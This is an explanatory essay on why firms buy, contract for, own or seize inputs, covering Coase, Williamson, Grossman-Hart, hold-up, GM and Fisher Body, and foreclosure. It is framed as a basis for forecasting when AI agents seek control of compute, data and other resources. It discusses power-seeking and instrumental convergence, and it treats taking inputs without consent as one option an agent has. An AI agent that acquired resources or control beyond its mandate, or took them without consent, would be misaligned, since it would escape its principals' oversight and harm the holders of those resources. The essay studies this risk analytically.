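# When goal-directed agents acquire control of inputs instead of contracting for them

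## Four ways to secure an input: buying, contracting, owning and taking

An input is anything an agent needs to reach its goal. A firm may need ore, rubber or electricity, while an AI agent, an AI system that plans and acts over many steps toward a goal, may need computing power, data or network access. An AI agent may act on its own account or for a principal, the person or firm it works for. Firms and AI agents can both trade for an input or acquire control of its source. Economists have studied that choice in firms since the 1930s, and the conditions that lead a company to buy its supplier are one basis for forecasting when AI agents in markets will seek control over resources.

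A steelmaker that needs iron ore can secure it in four ways. It can buy on the spot market, paying today's price for a cargo from any seller with ore of the right grade, with no promise about next month. It can sign a long-term contract that sets quantities, quality and a pricing formula for years ahead. It can own a mine, by opening one or buying one that already operates. Economists call it backward integration when a buyer moves to own or run the source of an input it used to buy. Finally, the steelmaker can take the ore, or the whole mine, without the holder's consent. There are also mixed forms, such as a mine that several steelmakers own together.

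### Why firms make some things and buy others

Economics textbooks of the 1930s described prices as the mechanism that directs resources. If ore sells for more in one town than in another, sellers ship it there until the gap closes. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Ronald Coase (1937) pointed out that managers direct resources inside a firm, so a workman moves from one department to another because a manager orders him to. Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production without any organisation, and what determines which work firms do themselves and which they leave to the market.

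Coase's answer was that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract saves some of that effort, but the further ahead it runs, the less the buyer knows about what it will want, so the buyer leaves the details open and settles them later. Once the buyer directs the seller's resources in this way, within limits set by the contract, the relationship becomes something like a firm. Coase thought this mattered far more for labour than for commodities, because the buyer and seller of a commodity can state the main items in advance. On that reasoning, a steelmaker would seldom need its own mine. Fifty years later he conceded that his focus on employment had misdirected attention (Tadelis and Williamson, 2012, *Transaction Cost Economics*).

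Coase also considered a simpler explanation, that some people like to command others. They would pay for the chance to give orders, for instance by offering their workers more than the market does. Coase set this explanation aside because in most firms the people who direct are paid to do it. In his account, people use control because it saves money, whether or not they enjoy it.

Coase used the same reasoning to explain why one firm does not run the whole economy. He held that organising work internally becomes more expensive as a firm grows, because managers make more mistakes and use resources less well. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or leaving it to another firm.

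Nobody could test Coase's statement until someone specified what raises and lowers the costs on either side. *Economic Governance* (2009), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, says the statement had little empirical content by itself. An economist could always point to some transaction cost after the fact. Oliver Williamson, who shared the prize, spent much of his career trying to specify in advance what makes those costs high or low.

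### Williamson's answer

Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, proposed that agents choose the arrangement with the lowest sum of production costs and transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, and writing, monitoring and enforcing a deal. Buying usually lowers production costs, because an outside supplier that serves many customers can work at a larger scale and pool their demands, so that one customer's slow month offsets another's busy one.

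Suppose an independent miner can produce ore for 80 dollars a tonne and the steelmaker's own mine can produce it for 88. Buying is then cheaper unless dealing with the miner costs over 8 dollars a tonne more than managing a mine does. Managing a mine costs money partly because the people who run it have weaker incentives, and because it takes up managers' attention and ties up capital.

In Williamson's theory, transaction costs arise from two facts about behaviour. The first is bounded rationality. People try to act sensibly but can take in, store and process only so much information, so they are, in a phrase he borrowed from Herbert Simon, "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". Every complex contract is therefore incomplete, meaning that it leaves some future events or duties unspecified or unenforceable. The second is opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile".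 An opportunist misstates facts, makes threats and promises it does not believe in, and keeps to the letter of an agreement when honouring its spirit would cost money.

The theory assumes both that people have limited foresight and that some are dishonest. Parties with unlimited foresight could write a contract for every contingency, and dishonesty would gain them nothing as long as courts enforced it. Parties who were reliably honest could sign a loose contract with a general promise to behave responsibly, and fill the gaps as they came up. Contracting becomes risky when contracts have gaps and at least some partners will exploit them. Williamson's argument requires only that buyers cannot easily tell in advance who will cheat, and that most people would if they stood to gain enough, not that everyone does.

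Williamson (1993) acknowledged in *Opportunism and its Critics* that opportunism drew more resistance than bounded rationality. In *Transaction cost economics*, a later overview for students, he stated the assumption more mildly, saying that most people do what they say most of the time and that the danger lies in the exceptional case where the stakes are high. *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, a critical essay, accepts that opportunism is real but argues that contracts also fail for several other reasons. If so, an agent with entirely honest partners might still have reason to prefer ownership.

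Williamson then named three features of a transaction that determine how much these problems cost. The most important is asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one trading relationship. A steelworks built beside a mine is specific to that mine because moving it would be prohibitively expensive. Skills can also be specific. Williamson borrowed an example from Michael Polanyi, who watched a Hungarian factory install a machine for blowing light bulbs. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but the Hungarian one ran for a year without producing a single flawless bulb, apparently because the factory lacked the know-how to run it. An agent that has sunk money into a specific asset is vulnerable to hold-up, in which its trading partner uses that investment to force better terms.

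Uncertainty matters because a deal needs adjusting only when circumstances change. In a market for standard ore with many sellers, each side can respond by trading with someone else. But when the deal involves a specific asset, the two sides have to agree on the adjustment, and either may spend time and money fighting over who gains from it.

Frequency, the third feature, affects whether a special arrangement is worth setting up. A steelmaker that receives ore every day can spread the cost of a joint committee, an arbitration procedure or a mining division over many deliveries instead of a single purchase. Williamson combined frequency with how specific the supplier's investment is, held uncertainty at a moderate level, and gave an example for each combination.

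| | Nonspecific | Mixed | Highly specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | Buying standard equipment | Buying customised equipment | Building a plant |
| Recurrent | Buying standard material | Buying customised material | Passing a half-finished product between linked sites |

He expected ordinary market purchase for everything in the left-hand column, however often it recurs. Occasional nonstandard purchases call for a contract with outside help, such as an arbitrator. Recurrent nonstandard dealings lead to relational contracts, which both sides keep because they value future dealings, whether or not a court would enforce the contracts. When dealings are recurrent and the investment is highly specific, as with ore from an adjacent mine, ownership becomes attractive.

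Williamson assumed that many suppliers compete at the outset, so his scheme leaves out a case that matters for scarce inputs, where one party already holds the only source. Tadelis and Williamson pass over frequency as ambiguous, because repeated dealings repay the cost of an in-house division but also give an outside supplier a reputation to protect. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), lists complexity, asset specificity and disturbances, omitting frequency. Of the original three features, asset specificity and uncertainty explain the most.

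### Ownership as control

A mine owner who would exploit gaps in a contract as an independent seller might be just as self-interested as the steelmaker's employee, so it isn't obvious why ownership should help. Grossman and Hart (1986) raised this objection in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* and answered it by defining what an owner has. A contract can transfer specific rights over an asset, such as the right to a certain tonnage in March, but listing every right the buyer might ever want would cost too much, so some decisions stay open. The owner of the asset has the right to make those decisions, which is called the residual control right. A steelmaker that buys a mine therefore gains the right to decide everything about it that no contract settles.

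In their example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer. News then makes a second print run profitable, but the contract has no provision for one, so the owner of the press decides whether it runs. Similarly, a contract for ore might fix tonnage and iron content but omit phosphorus, an impurity that makes steel brittle. If the miner moves to a part of the deposit with more phosphorus, the steelmaker can protest or offer money. If it owned the mine, it could order the diggers back.

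In Grossman and Hart's model, ownership changes only who decides when the contract gives no answer. It gives the buyer no information that an audit clause could not supply, and it makes no provision cheaper to write. By this measure, the label "employee" means little. An insurance company that owns its agents' client lists and other important assets is as integrated as one with a salaried sales force, even if the agents are formally independent.

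Controlling an asset also does not mean controlling the people who run it. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) discussed a power plant that buys the coal mine next door. The purchase helps because the new owner can dismiss a mine manager who refuses an order. An irreplaceable manager would keep her bargaining power and could demand a huge raise for doing what the owner wants. The value of owning a source therefore depends on how far the owner can operate it without the cooperation of the people who ran it before.

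### Buying a mine and taking one

The steelmaker gains control of a mine whether it buys the mine or seizes it. But a purchase is a trade, so the steelmaker has to pay and the owner can refuse to sell. In the Grossman and Hart model, one firm buys another when gaining control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than losing control lowers the productivity of the seller's, so some price leaves both better off. A steelmaker that seizes a mine pays its holder nothing, so it has no reason to limit itself to cases where its gain exceeds the holder's loss.

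The economist Francis Edgeworth drew this distinction in 1881, writing that a self-interested agent may act with or without the consent of the people it affects. He called the two cases "contract" and "war" (quoted in Skaperdas and Vaidya, *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, 2025). Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, described them as two ways of making a living. Production and exchange increase total wealth, while predation and conflict redistribute it, minus whatever the struggle uses up.

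Hirshleifer complained that mainstream economics had studied production and exchange almost exclusively. Skaperdas and Vaidya trace the neglect of taking to an assumption that economists rarely state, that the enforcement of property rights is perfect and free. Under that assumption theft is never worthwhile, so the analysis excludes taking from the steelmaker's options from the start. Grossman and Hart mention force once, when they say that an owner has all rights to use an asset except those it has given away and those that a government or someone else has taken by force. Their theory can explain why an agent would want control of a mine and when buying it is better than contracting. But whether the agent would rather buy the mine or seize it depends on how well the holder and the law protect it, which the theory holds fixed.

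Consent is not always easy to judge. Hirshleifer stressed that the possibility of conflict affects exchange, since what each side will accept depends partly on what would happen if talks broke down. If a mine owner signs because the buyer would otherwise send armed men, the owner has not meaningfully consented, and the sale counts as taking. Lawsuits and lobbying are harder to classify because both can legally transfer an asset against its holder's will.

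### Why firms serve as evidence about AI agents

Firms, like AI agents, pursue goals and need inputs that others hold. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, control or influence because they help with many possible goals. Worries about it often rest on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. Firms have left records of when they chose control and when they kept trading. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points to Paul Joskow's studies of coal mines and power plants, which found short, simple contracts where asset specificity was low, and contracts of up to fifty years or common ownership where it was extreme. The Academy adds that the owners need not have understood the logic, and that, more plausibly, firms with the wrong boundaries earned less and were less likely to survive. Such records are good evidence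 about which arrangements are profitable, but weaker evidence about what a new agent will choose before competition has weeded out agents that choose badly.

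## How a specialised investment exposes an agent to hold-up

Some of the power plants that Joskow studied stand beside the coal mines that supply them. Before a company builds such a plant, it can collect offers from many mine owners and make them compete. Once the plant is built, the company cannot move it, and coal from anywhere else would have to arrive by rail at extra cost. The mine owner may depend on the plant just as heavily if it dug the mine to serve that one customer. Williamson called this change from bidding among many parties to exchange between a few the "fundamental transformation", and it applies both while the contract runs and when it comes up for renewal.

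When two sides depend on each other, either can try to renegotiate. If the mine owner says that digging has become more expensive, the power company has to compare the new price with the cost of bringing in coal by rail, because the offers it turned down years ago no longer help it. *The holdup game* (2020) credits Victor Goldberg with bringing the term "hold-up" into modern economics in 1976. In Goldberg's example too, a firm can choose among several suppliers until it has located its plants, and then has to deal with one that faces little competition.

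### What a partner can demand

The most that a partner can extract in this way is the quasi-rent. This is an asset's value in its present use minus its value in the next best use, once the owner has sunk its cost:

quasi-rent = value in present use − value in next best use

The formula leaves out what the owner paid for the asset, because the owner cannot get that money back whatever it does next. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press whose owner prints for a publisher at 5,500 dollars a day. Running the press costs 1,500 dollars a day and paying off its purchase takes another 4,000, so the owner just breaks even. After running costs, the press earns 4,000 dollars a day where it is and would earn 1,000 elsewhere, so the quasi-rent is 3,000 dollars a day. A publisher who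 knew these figures could cut its payment to just over 2,500 dollars a day, and the owner would still do better to accept than to move the press.

A second publisher nearby, willing to pay 3,500 dollars for the same service, would limit the damage. The next best use would then be worth 2,000 dollars a day after running costs, and the first publisher could take no more than 2,000. (Klein and colleagues keep the name quasi-rent for the 3,000 and call the 2,000 its appropriable part.)

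The publisher is exposed too, especially if it prints a daily newspaper. The press owner can claim a breakdown or unusually high maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove in court. Even if a court would enforce a clear contract, a threat to stop the press can work because the newspaper loses money every day the case lasts. Klein and colleagues used this to explain who owns printing presses. Newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't, because printing a book can be delayed or moved to a press anywhere in the country. Magazines are in between, and their publishers tend to sign long contracts with outside printers.

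A quasi-rent differs from a monopoly profit. An installed printing press has a quasi-rent if moving it is expensive, even if anyone is free to set up a press. A taxi licence earns a monopoly profit in a city that caps the number of licences, but no single partner can hold the owner up, because the owner can sell the licence to any driver at the same price.

### Kinds of specificity

Williamson sorted specialised assets by what ties them to a partner. Site specificity comes from location, as with the power plant beside the mine. Klein and colleagues gave the example of oil wells and refineries connected by a single pipeline. Once all three are in place, the wells and refineries are worth much less without the pipeline, so the pipeline's owner can demand better terms. Physical specificity comes from an asset's design. A die that stamps body panels for a Ford Mustang is useless to any other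 carmaker.

Human specificity lies in what people know, such as an engineer's familiarity with one customer's machines. It often builds up while a contract runs, so two firms can become dependent on each other without either deciding to. Dedicated capacity is ordinary equipment that a supplier installs because one large customer has promised to buy. Other customers could use its output, but too few of them may want it if the large one leaves. Klein notes in *Asset specificity and holdups* that Williamson also counted timing and brand names as forms of specificity.

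An agent can partly choose how specialised its assets become. A buyer can often redesign a product to use more standard parts, at some loss of performance, and an AI agent could write its software to run on any provider's chips instead of tuning it to one. Klein and colleagues expected firms that fear a hold-up to specialise less, hold larger inventories and pay for standby facilities that they would not otherwise need. These precautions use up resources, in addition to any money that hold-up moves from one firm to another.

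### Why the investment may never happen

Suppose a supplier makes a unit that is worth 10 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. The supplier can spend 8 to adapt the unit, which would make it worth 22 to the buyer. Adaptation adds 12 in value at a cost of 8, a net gain of 4. But the two firms cannot describe the adaptation well enough for a court to enforce a price for it, so they settle the price after the supplier has done the work.

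If they have equal bargaining power, they split whatever the unit is then worth. Each gets 5 from an unadapted unit and 11 from an adapted one. The supplier would spend 8 to gain 6, so it doesn't adapt the unit, and together they lose the net gain of 4 that adapting it would have produced.

The buyer could try to prevent this by promising a better price. Any price between 13 and 17 would leave both firms better off than no adaptation. But once the supplier has spent the 8, the buyer can break its promise and offer 11, because the supplier has nowhere else to sell. A supplier that foresees this will not adapt, even if the buyer meant what it said. A single owner of both businesses has no price to negotiate, so it compares the 12 that adaptation adds with the 8 it costs and goes ahead.

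The outcome depends on the equal split and on who pays. A supplier that expected to keep more than two-thirds of the added value would adapt without any change of ownership. The adaptation would also happen if each firm paid 4, since each would receive 6 in return. Sharing the cost works when both firms can check it, as with an invoice for tools, but is much harder when the cost is an engineer's time and attention. Option contracts and a concern for reputation can also lead the supplier to invest.

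Klein and colleagues expected the costs of contracting to rise with the size of the quasi-rent, because a larger quasi-rent makes cheating more profitable and leads the parties to spend more on lawyers to prevent it. They assumed that the costs of running an asset in-house do not vary systematically with the quasi-rent. They therefore predicted that a larger quasi-rent makes common ownership more likely. The second assumption is weaker than the first, and the property-rights theory of the firm challenges it.

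### Ownership can move the hold-up elsewhere

The single owner in the example is a simplification, because a merged firm still has two managers who may want different things. Grossman and Hart built their 1986 model around this difficulty, and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Oliver Hart and John Moore, 1990) extended it. In the 1986 model, the parties bargain without friction after they invest, so they always reach the best deal still available. All the losses come from investments they didn't make beforehand. Owning an asset matters because it determines what each party could do if bargaining failed, and therefore how much of the gain each can claim. A party that expects to claim more will invest more, so transferring control strengthens the new owner's incentive to invest and weakens the previous owner's.

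The earlier example shows both effects. Suppose the buyer purchases the supplier's workshop and keeps the supplier on as its manager. Any competent mechanic can do the adaptation, so the new owner pays the 8, keeps the whole 12 and is 4 better off. The manager, however, has an idea for serving the workshop's other customers. It would add 15 but would take effort that he values at 9 and that no contract can specify. When he owned the workshop, he would have kept the full 15. Now he needs the owner's permission to use the machines and the owner needs his know-how, so they would split the 15 equally. His 7.5 would not cover his effort, so he drops the idea. The merger therefore gains 4 from the adaptation but loses the net 6 that the idea would have produced.

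If the supplier's idea had added only 5 at a cost of 3, the merger would have sacrificed a net gain of 2 and still been worth doing. The decision depends on whose investment is worth more. The merger also gains nothing if the former supplier is the only person who can do the adaptation. As an employee, he would bear the cost of 8 and still have to bargain for half of the 12. He would do better to own the buyer's business, so that nobody could bargain the gain away from him. Hart and Moore show that a person whose skills are indispensable to an asset should own it.

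Williamson and the property-rights theorists agree that specialised investments matter but disagree about how. For Williamson, the main problem is that the parties haggle when something unexpected happens after they sign, and a common boss can cut the haggling short. Which party made the specialised investment matters little in his account, because either party's investment gives them more to haggle over. He therefore expects more common ownership where investments are more specialised.

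In Grossman and Hart's property-rights theory, the buyer should own the source if the buyer's own effort matters most. If the supplier's effort matters most, the supplier should stay independent or buy the buyer, however large the quasi-rent. When a supplier's know-how becomes more valuable to a single customer, Williamson would therefore expect the customer to be more likely to buy the supplier, while Grossman and Hart would expect the customer to be less likely to do so. A machine that anyone could pay for adds to the stakes in Williamson's account, but the property-rights theory counts only investments that no contract can require, which are often a manager's own effort and learning.

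### General Motors and Fisher Body

For decades economists illustrated hold-up with General Motors (GM) and its supplier of car bodies, Fisher Body. In 1919 GM agreed to buy its closed bodies, those with a roof and windows, from Fisher for ten years. The price was Fisher's costs plus 17.6 per cent, and Fisher could not charge GM more than it charged other customers for similar bodies. GM also bought 60 per cent of Fisher's shares for 27.6 million dollars. *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics* (Langlois, 2018) calls this stake non-controlling. For five years a voting trust held GM's shares. Fisher had named two of the trust's four members, and the trust could act only if all four agreed. In 1926 GM bought the other 40 per cent of Fisher.

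Klein and colleagues explained GM's purchase of Fisher as an escape from a hold-up. Fisher had to build a lot of capacity for GM, which might then have threatened to buy elsewhere. GM's promise to buy only from Fisher removed that threat, but it also meant GM could not switch suppliers if Fisher took advantage of it. The pricing formula was meant to protect GM from this. Then demand for closed cars soared. Fisher was now making many more bodies for each dollar of capital, and GM thought the price too high. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to GM's assembly plants. By 1924, in this account, GM found the arrangement intolerable. In later articles Klein added that Fisher had used too much labour and shipped bodies too far, because the formula paid it an extra 17.6 cents on every dollar it spent on wages and transport.

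In 2000, several papers challenged the Fisher Body story. Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) counts five, written independently, that disputed the facts or their interpretation. In *The Fable of Fisher Body*, Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000) concluded that dealings between General Motors and Fisher Body before the merger showed trust rather than opportunism.

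Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, denied that any hold-up took place. As a student touring American factories in 1932, he had considered specialised equipment as a reason for mergers, but he dropped the idea after businessmen told him that a customer could buy the equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. He also visited A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames, mainly for GM, using machinery largely specific to GM's cars. The two firms worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

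Coase then listed eight body plants that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925, all near GM factories. The evidence for the opposite view came from Alfred Sloan, GM's former president, who testified in an antitrust case almost thirty years later that Fisher's unwillingness to invest in plants had handicapped GM. Coase read this as a dispute about who should pay for the plants, and he found that GM had paid for at least one of them. He also thought it absurd that the Fisher brothers would have cheated a company they were helping to run. Fred Fisher had joined GM's executive committee in 1922, and Lawrence Fisher became head of Cadillac in 1925.

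If there was no hold-up, GM must have had other reasons to buy. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, looked for them in trial exhibits and in the papers of Pierre du Pont, who had run GM before Sloan. He found that GM mainly wanted the brothers to work for it. It lacked the knowledge to make closed bodies in 1919, and it had tried to hire four of the brothers before it bought shares in their company. In 1924, GM was worried that their employment contracts were about to run out. It kept them by giving them a stake in its bonus plan, which tied their income to GM's results and left them little reason to overcharge it.

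By late 1925 GM had further reasons to want all of Fisher. It planned a large expansion and wanted to design bodies and chassis together. It also wanted Fisher's full capacity for itself, but Fisher was enlarging a plant to serve Chrysler. The two firms also disagreed about where to make bodies for Buick, whose factory was in Flint, Michigan. GM wanted a body plant next to the factory, while Fisher preferred to keep shipping bodies from Detroit, 57 miles away.

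In his reply, *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) conceded that 12 of the 14 assembly plants Fisher built or bought between 1919 and 1924 were near GM factories, and that the contract had worked well in those years. He still argued that Fisher had held up GM, but now dated the hold-up to 1925, when Fisher would not build in Flint. Freeland had pointed out that the voting trust expired in October 1924, after which GM could have used its 60 per cent stake to overrule the Fisher brothers. Klein answered in his later essay that GM could not legally vote its shares against the interests of Fisher's other shareholders.

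The later essay also gives the hold-up an earlier date, 1922. Fisher agreed to build next to GM's factories only after GM had put up half of the new capital, while the pricing formula stayed the same. Suppose Fisher needs 100 dollars of plant for every 100 dollars it spends on wages and materials. The formula pays it 17.60 dollars towards the cost of that plant. If GM supplies half the plant, Fisher receives the same 17.60 dollars on 50 dollars of its own money, so its return doubles. In this account no plant is in the wrong place, which is consistent with Coase's list.

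This hold-up is more plausible than the one in the 1978 article, but there is little evidence for it. Coase had learned in 1932 that customers normally paid for equipment dedicated to their own use, so GM's payments do not show that Fisher Body forced them. According to a 1922 memorandum, Fred Fisher proposed that the new plants be built on Chevrolet's land and that Fisher Body lease them, and the rent would have reduced the gain. The new version is also hard to reconcile with Klein's earlier statement that the contract functioned well until 1924.

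The example is no longer evidence that Fisher exploited its contract by putting plants in the wrong places. It also does not support Klein and colleagues' emphasis on stamping dies, since Klein now accepts that GM bought and owned the dies for its bodies. But they are still right that a promise to buy from one supplier protects that supplier's investment and exposes the buyer to hold-up, whether or not Fisher took advantage of this.

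Coase and Freeland both accept that the dispute over Flint happened, too. Fisher had sound reasons to resist, because Detroit was its largest plant and served other customers. Ownership let GM settle the question, which the contract had not done. GM announced the Flint plant within weeks of the purchase, opened it in November 1926 and closed the Detroit plant the next year. This is the residual control that Grossman and Hart described, and it would have been worth having even if neither side had behaved badly.

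The best-documented hold-up between the two came eight years after the merger. The brothers had lost their fortunes in the Depression, and in March 1934 they threatened to leave GM together unless it gave them an option to buy its shares at the current price. They expected the price to rise. *The holdup game* quotes William du Pont describing the demand as "almost a hold up". Lawyers for the DuPont company, GM's largest shareholder, advised that neither company could legally grant the option, so senior executives of the two companies gave the brothers options to buy 100,000 of the executives' own GM shares at 40 dollars each.

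Freeland concluded that buying Fisher solved GM's problems with plants but made it more vulnerable to the people who ran them. Hart had used the same case to argue that GM's ownership of the plants would weaken the people who worked in them, because they would struggle to find similar plants elsewhere. But the Fisher brothers still had leverage, because they had deliberately kept the body business separate and nobody else at GM understood it well. Sloan had allowed this in the hope of winning their loyalty. Most independent makers of closed bodies had also disappeared since the merger, which left GM with fewer alternatives. After the 1934 settlement, GM retired the two eldest brothers, released the options to the others in yearly instalments, and put its own managers in charge of the body division.

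## How uncertainty, shortage and rivalry favour control

General Motors bought the rest of Fisher Body after its plans had outgrown their contract. An agent may want control of an input when circumstances are changing, because an owner can adapt the source without a partner's agreement. It may also fear that the input will run short, or hope to keep it from rivals. People often treat these motives as one because all three can lead to the same purchase, but they arise under different conditions, and a good contract can replace ownership more easily for some than for others.

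### Adapting to change

In Williamson's account, uncertainty favours ownership mainly when assets are also specific. Suppose a steelmaker and a mine have built their plants around each other. Every time circumstances change, they lose 20 in haggling and delay, whereas a single owner of both would lose 5. Owning the mine costs the steelmaker 6 a year more than buying the ore. If circumstances change once every five years, ownership saves an average of 3 a year and isn't worth its cost. If they change every second year, it saves 7.5 and is. In general, ownership pays when

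changes per year × (cost per change between two firms − cost per change under one owner) > extra yearly cost of ownership

Now suppose the ore is a standard grade with many sellers. When the steelmaker's needs change, it can switch supplier at a cost of 1, while reorganising its own mine would still cost 5. The bracket is now negative, so each further change makes ownership less attractive. Similarly, an agent that rents computing power by the hour can switch when a better chip comes out, while an agent that bought chips still owns the old ones.

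The calculation assumes that a common boss settles disagreements cheaply and that ownership costs 6 a year however uncertain the business is. Bresnahan and Levin (2012) point out in *Vertical Integration and Market Structure* that Williamson's theory leaves the second assumption unstated. If uncertain businesses are also harder to manage from the inside, the case for owning them is weaker than the formula suggests.

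Foss (2007), in *"Disturbances" in Transaction Cost Economics*, recounts that Williamson made the frequency of "disturbances" a determinant of how firms organise in a 1991 article. *Williamson (1991)* (2010), a set of study notes on that article, summarises his distinction between changes that each party can handle alone and changes that need a joint response. If scrap metal becomes more expensive, each steelworks can respond to the price by using less. But if a mine reaches a seam of different ore, the mine, the railway and the furnaces may all have to change in step, and they cannot learn how from the price of ore. Long-term contracts cope worst with frequent changes of the second kind because both sides must consent to each adjustment, whereas a spot buyer can leave and an owner can order the change.

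Uncertainty can favour buying even when the input is specialised. Kranton and Minehart (2000), in *Networks versus vertical integration*, compared manufacturers that make their own specialised inputs with manufacturers that share a network of suppliers. They found that networks can produce more total value when demand swings widely from one manufacturer to another. If three manufacturers are rarely busy at the same time, for instance, two suppliers may be enough, whereas three manufacturers making their own inputs would need three plants. Individual firms may also prefer the network, even without long-term contracts. The advantage of buying depends on whether a supplier's investment can serve several customers or only one.

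### Securing supply in a shortage

An agent may want control of even a standard input if it might be unable to get any. This can happen because many sellers set prices before they know how much buyers will want. Some buyers may then go without, and at other times some stock may go unsold. In a textbook market, by contrast, the price rises until everyone still willing to pay is served.

*Vertical Integration in Competitive Markets under Uncertainty* (Carlton, 1979) showed how this can lead firms to make part of what they need. Suppose an input costs 10 per unit to make, and an independent supplier sells four of every five units it makes while the fifth spoils. The supplier has to charge 12.50 to break even. A buyer that is certain to use a unit can save 2.50 by making it in-house. But if the buyer would use the unit only half the time, making it in-house costs 20 per unit used, so buying is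 cheaper. Firms in this position make what they will almost certainly need and buy the rest.

This raises the price for everyone else, because once the steady demand has moved in-house, outside suppliers serve only the irregular part. If they now sell just five units in eight, they have to charge 16. *Rate of Return Regulation and Vertical Integration Under Uncertainty* (Rozek, 1982) summarises the welfare effect in Carlton's model as ambiguous. Integrated firms either produce more of the input or satisfy fewer customers than separate firms do, but they coordinate the stages of production better and so are more likely to adopt socially desirable technologies.

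How much an agent should pay for security depends on how likely a shortage is and how much it would hurt. Suppose that a missing input would cost the agent 100, and that controlling the source costs 6 a year more than buying. With a 10 per cent chance of a shortage each year, control avoids an expected loss of 10, so it is worth the extra 6. The break-even chance is 6 per cent, provided that a source under the agent's control never fails. But an agent's own source can fail too, as when a mine floods. If control removes only half the risk, the chance of a shortage has to exceed 12 per cent for control to be worthwhile.

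A contract that puts the agent first in the queue would protect it as well as owning a mine, without the work of running one, if the supplier kept to it. But the supplier is most tempted to break the contract in a shortage, which is when the agent needs it. If the contract price is 20 and a desperate buyer offers 90, the supplier gains 70 by breaking the contract, so it will comply only if damages and lost future business would cost it more than 70. Where suppliers do keep such contracts, ownership adds little. Bresnahan and Levin note that there is little evidence that power plants owning the coal mine next door do better than those with long-term contracts.

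Control also changes how much of the input its owner produces. Rozek modelled a risk-averse regulated monopolist, such as an oil pipeline company, facing uncertain demand. An independent company mainly fears being left with output or capacity it can't sell, so it limits production. A company that also uses the output in its own downstream business fears running short, so it may produce more.

Bolton and Whinston (1993), in *Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance*, studied several buyers competing for an input in limited supply. When one buyer integrates with the supplier, its supply becomes more secure, but the other buyers' supply may become less secure. The merging firms have no reason to count that harm, so control can be profitable for them even if it is wasteful overall.

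Riordan (2005) explains in *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* that the waste can take the form of overinvestment. Suppose firm A owns a mine with one spare cargo of ore. A could earn 40 from the cargo and firm B could earn 100, so A sells it to B. If they split the gain of 60 equally, B pays 70. A could then spend 6 on equipment that would let it earn 60 from the cargo instead of 40. A would still sell the ore to B, so the equipment would sit idle, but A could now hold out for 80. A would gain 10 by spending 6, while the two firms together would be 6 worse off.

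B, by contrast, may invest too little because A can claim part of any extra value through a higher price (hold-up). A's equipment would have some social value if B occasionally did not need the ore, but A's private gain would be larger, so A would still tend to spend too much. All of this can happen even if A and B are not competitors, as long as they want the same scarce input.

### Keeping an input from rivals

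When A and B do compete, A has a further reason to want the mine, because controlling it would let A deny the input to B or charge B more for it. Controlling an input for this purpose is called foreclosure. In the 1960s and 1970s, Chicago School economists argued that a monopolist of an input gains nothing from foreclosure. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) quotes Posner and Easterbrook's version of the argument, that "there is only one monopoly profit to be made in a chain of production."

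Suppose one mine owns all the ore and can dig it at no cost. Each unit of ore makes one unit of steel, also at no cost, and the price of steel is 12 minus the number of units sold. The most anyone can earn from this market is 36, by selling 6 units at a price of 6. If many steelmakers compete, the mine can charge them 6 for each unit of ore. Competition then keeps the price of steel at 6, so the mine collects the whole 36 and would gain nothing by buying a steelmaker. Riordan notes that essentially the same argument applies in reverse, to a steel monopolist that buys from many competing mines.

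A merger can even make steel cheaper. If there is only one steelmaker and the mine still charges it 6, the steelmaker adds a markup and sells 3 units at a price of 9. The mine earns 18 and the steelmaker 9. A single owner would sell 6 units at a price of 6 and earn 36, so both the firms and their customers would gain. The firms could get the same result without merging if the steelmaker paid the mine a fixed fee and bought ore at cost.

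Hart and Tirole found a flaw in the Chicago argument, which assumes that the monopolist can keep its promises. Suppose there are two steelmakers, and the mine offers each of them 3 units of ore for a flat fee of 18, hoping to collect 36. Once the first has accepted, the mine can secretly sell the second 4 units. The price of steel falls to 5, so the second steelmaker's 4 units bring in 20, and it will pay more than 18 for them. The first steelmaker earns only 15 from ore that cost it 18. If it foresees this, it will refuse the original offer. The mine stops gaining from secret sales only when each steelmaker has 4 units, at which point steel sells for 4 and the mine can collect no more than 32.

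If the mine merges with one of the steelmakers, every unit it sells to the other steelmaker lowers the price of its own steel. The merged firm therefore stops supplying the other steelmaker, sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns the full 36. The merger raises the owners' profit by 4, before any added cost of running the combined firm, so they gain if that cost is less than 4. Steel buyers pay 6 per unit instead of 4.

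An exclusive contract with one steelmaker could in principle do the same. But Hart and Tirole point out that the steelmaker would have to check what the mine ships to others, which is hard without control of the mine's trucks and stocks. Third parties could also buy ore and resell it to the excluded rival, and courts have been hostile to exclusive contracts that they think shut out competitors. If the contract were enforceable, or if every offer were public, the mine would have no need to merge, so the Chicago reply holds best where contracts can be enforced.

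Riordan lists other conditions that the reply depends on:

- The monopolist must be able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Large buyers can bargain, and owning one of them strengthens the monopolist's hand against the others, because it profits from their absence while the talks drag on.
- Buyers must need the input in fixed proportions. If steelmakers can use scrap instead of ore, a high ore price drives them to scrap, and the mine can prevent that by owning steelworks.
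- Nobody must be holding the price of the input down. A monopolist whose regulator caps that price cannot collect its full profit there, and may try to collect it in the next market.
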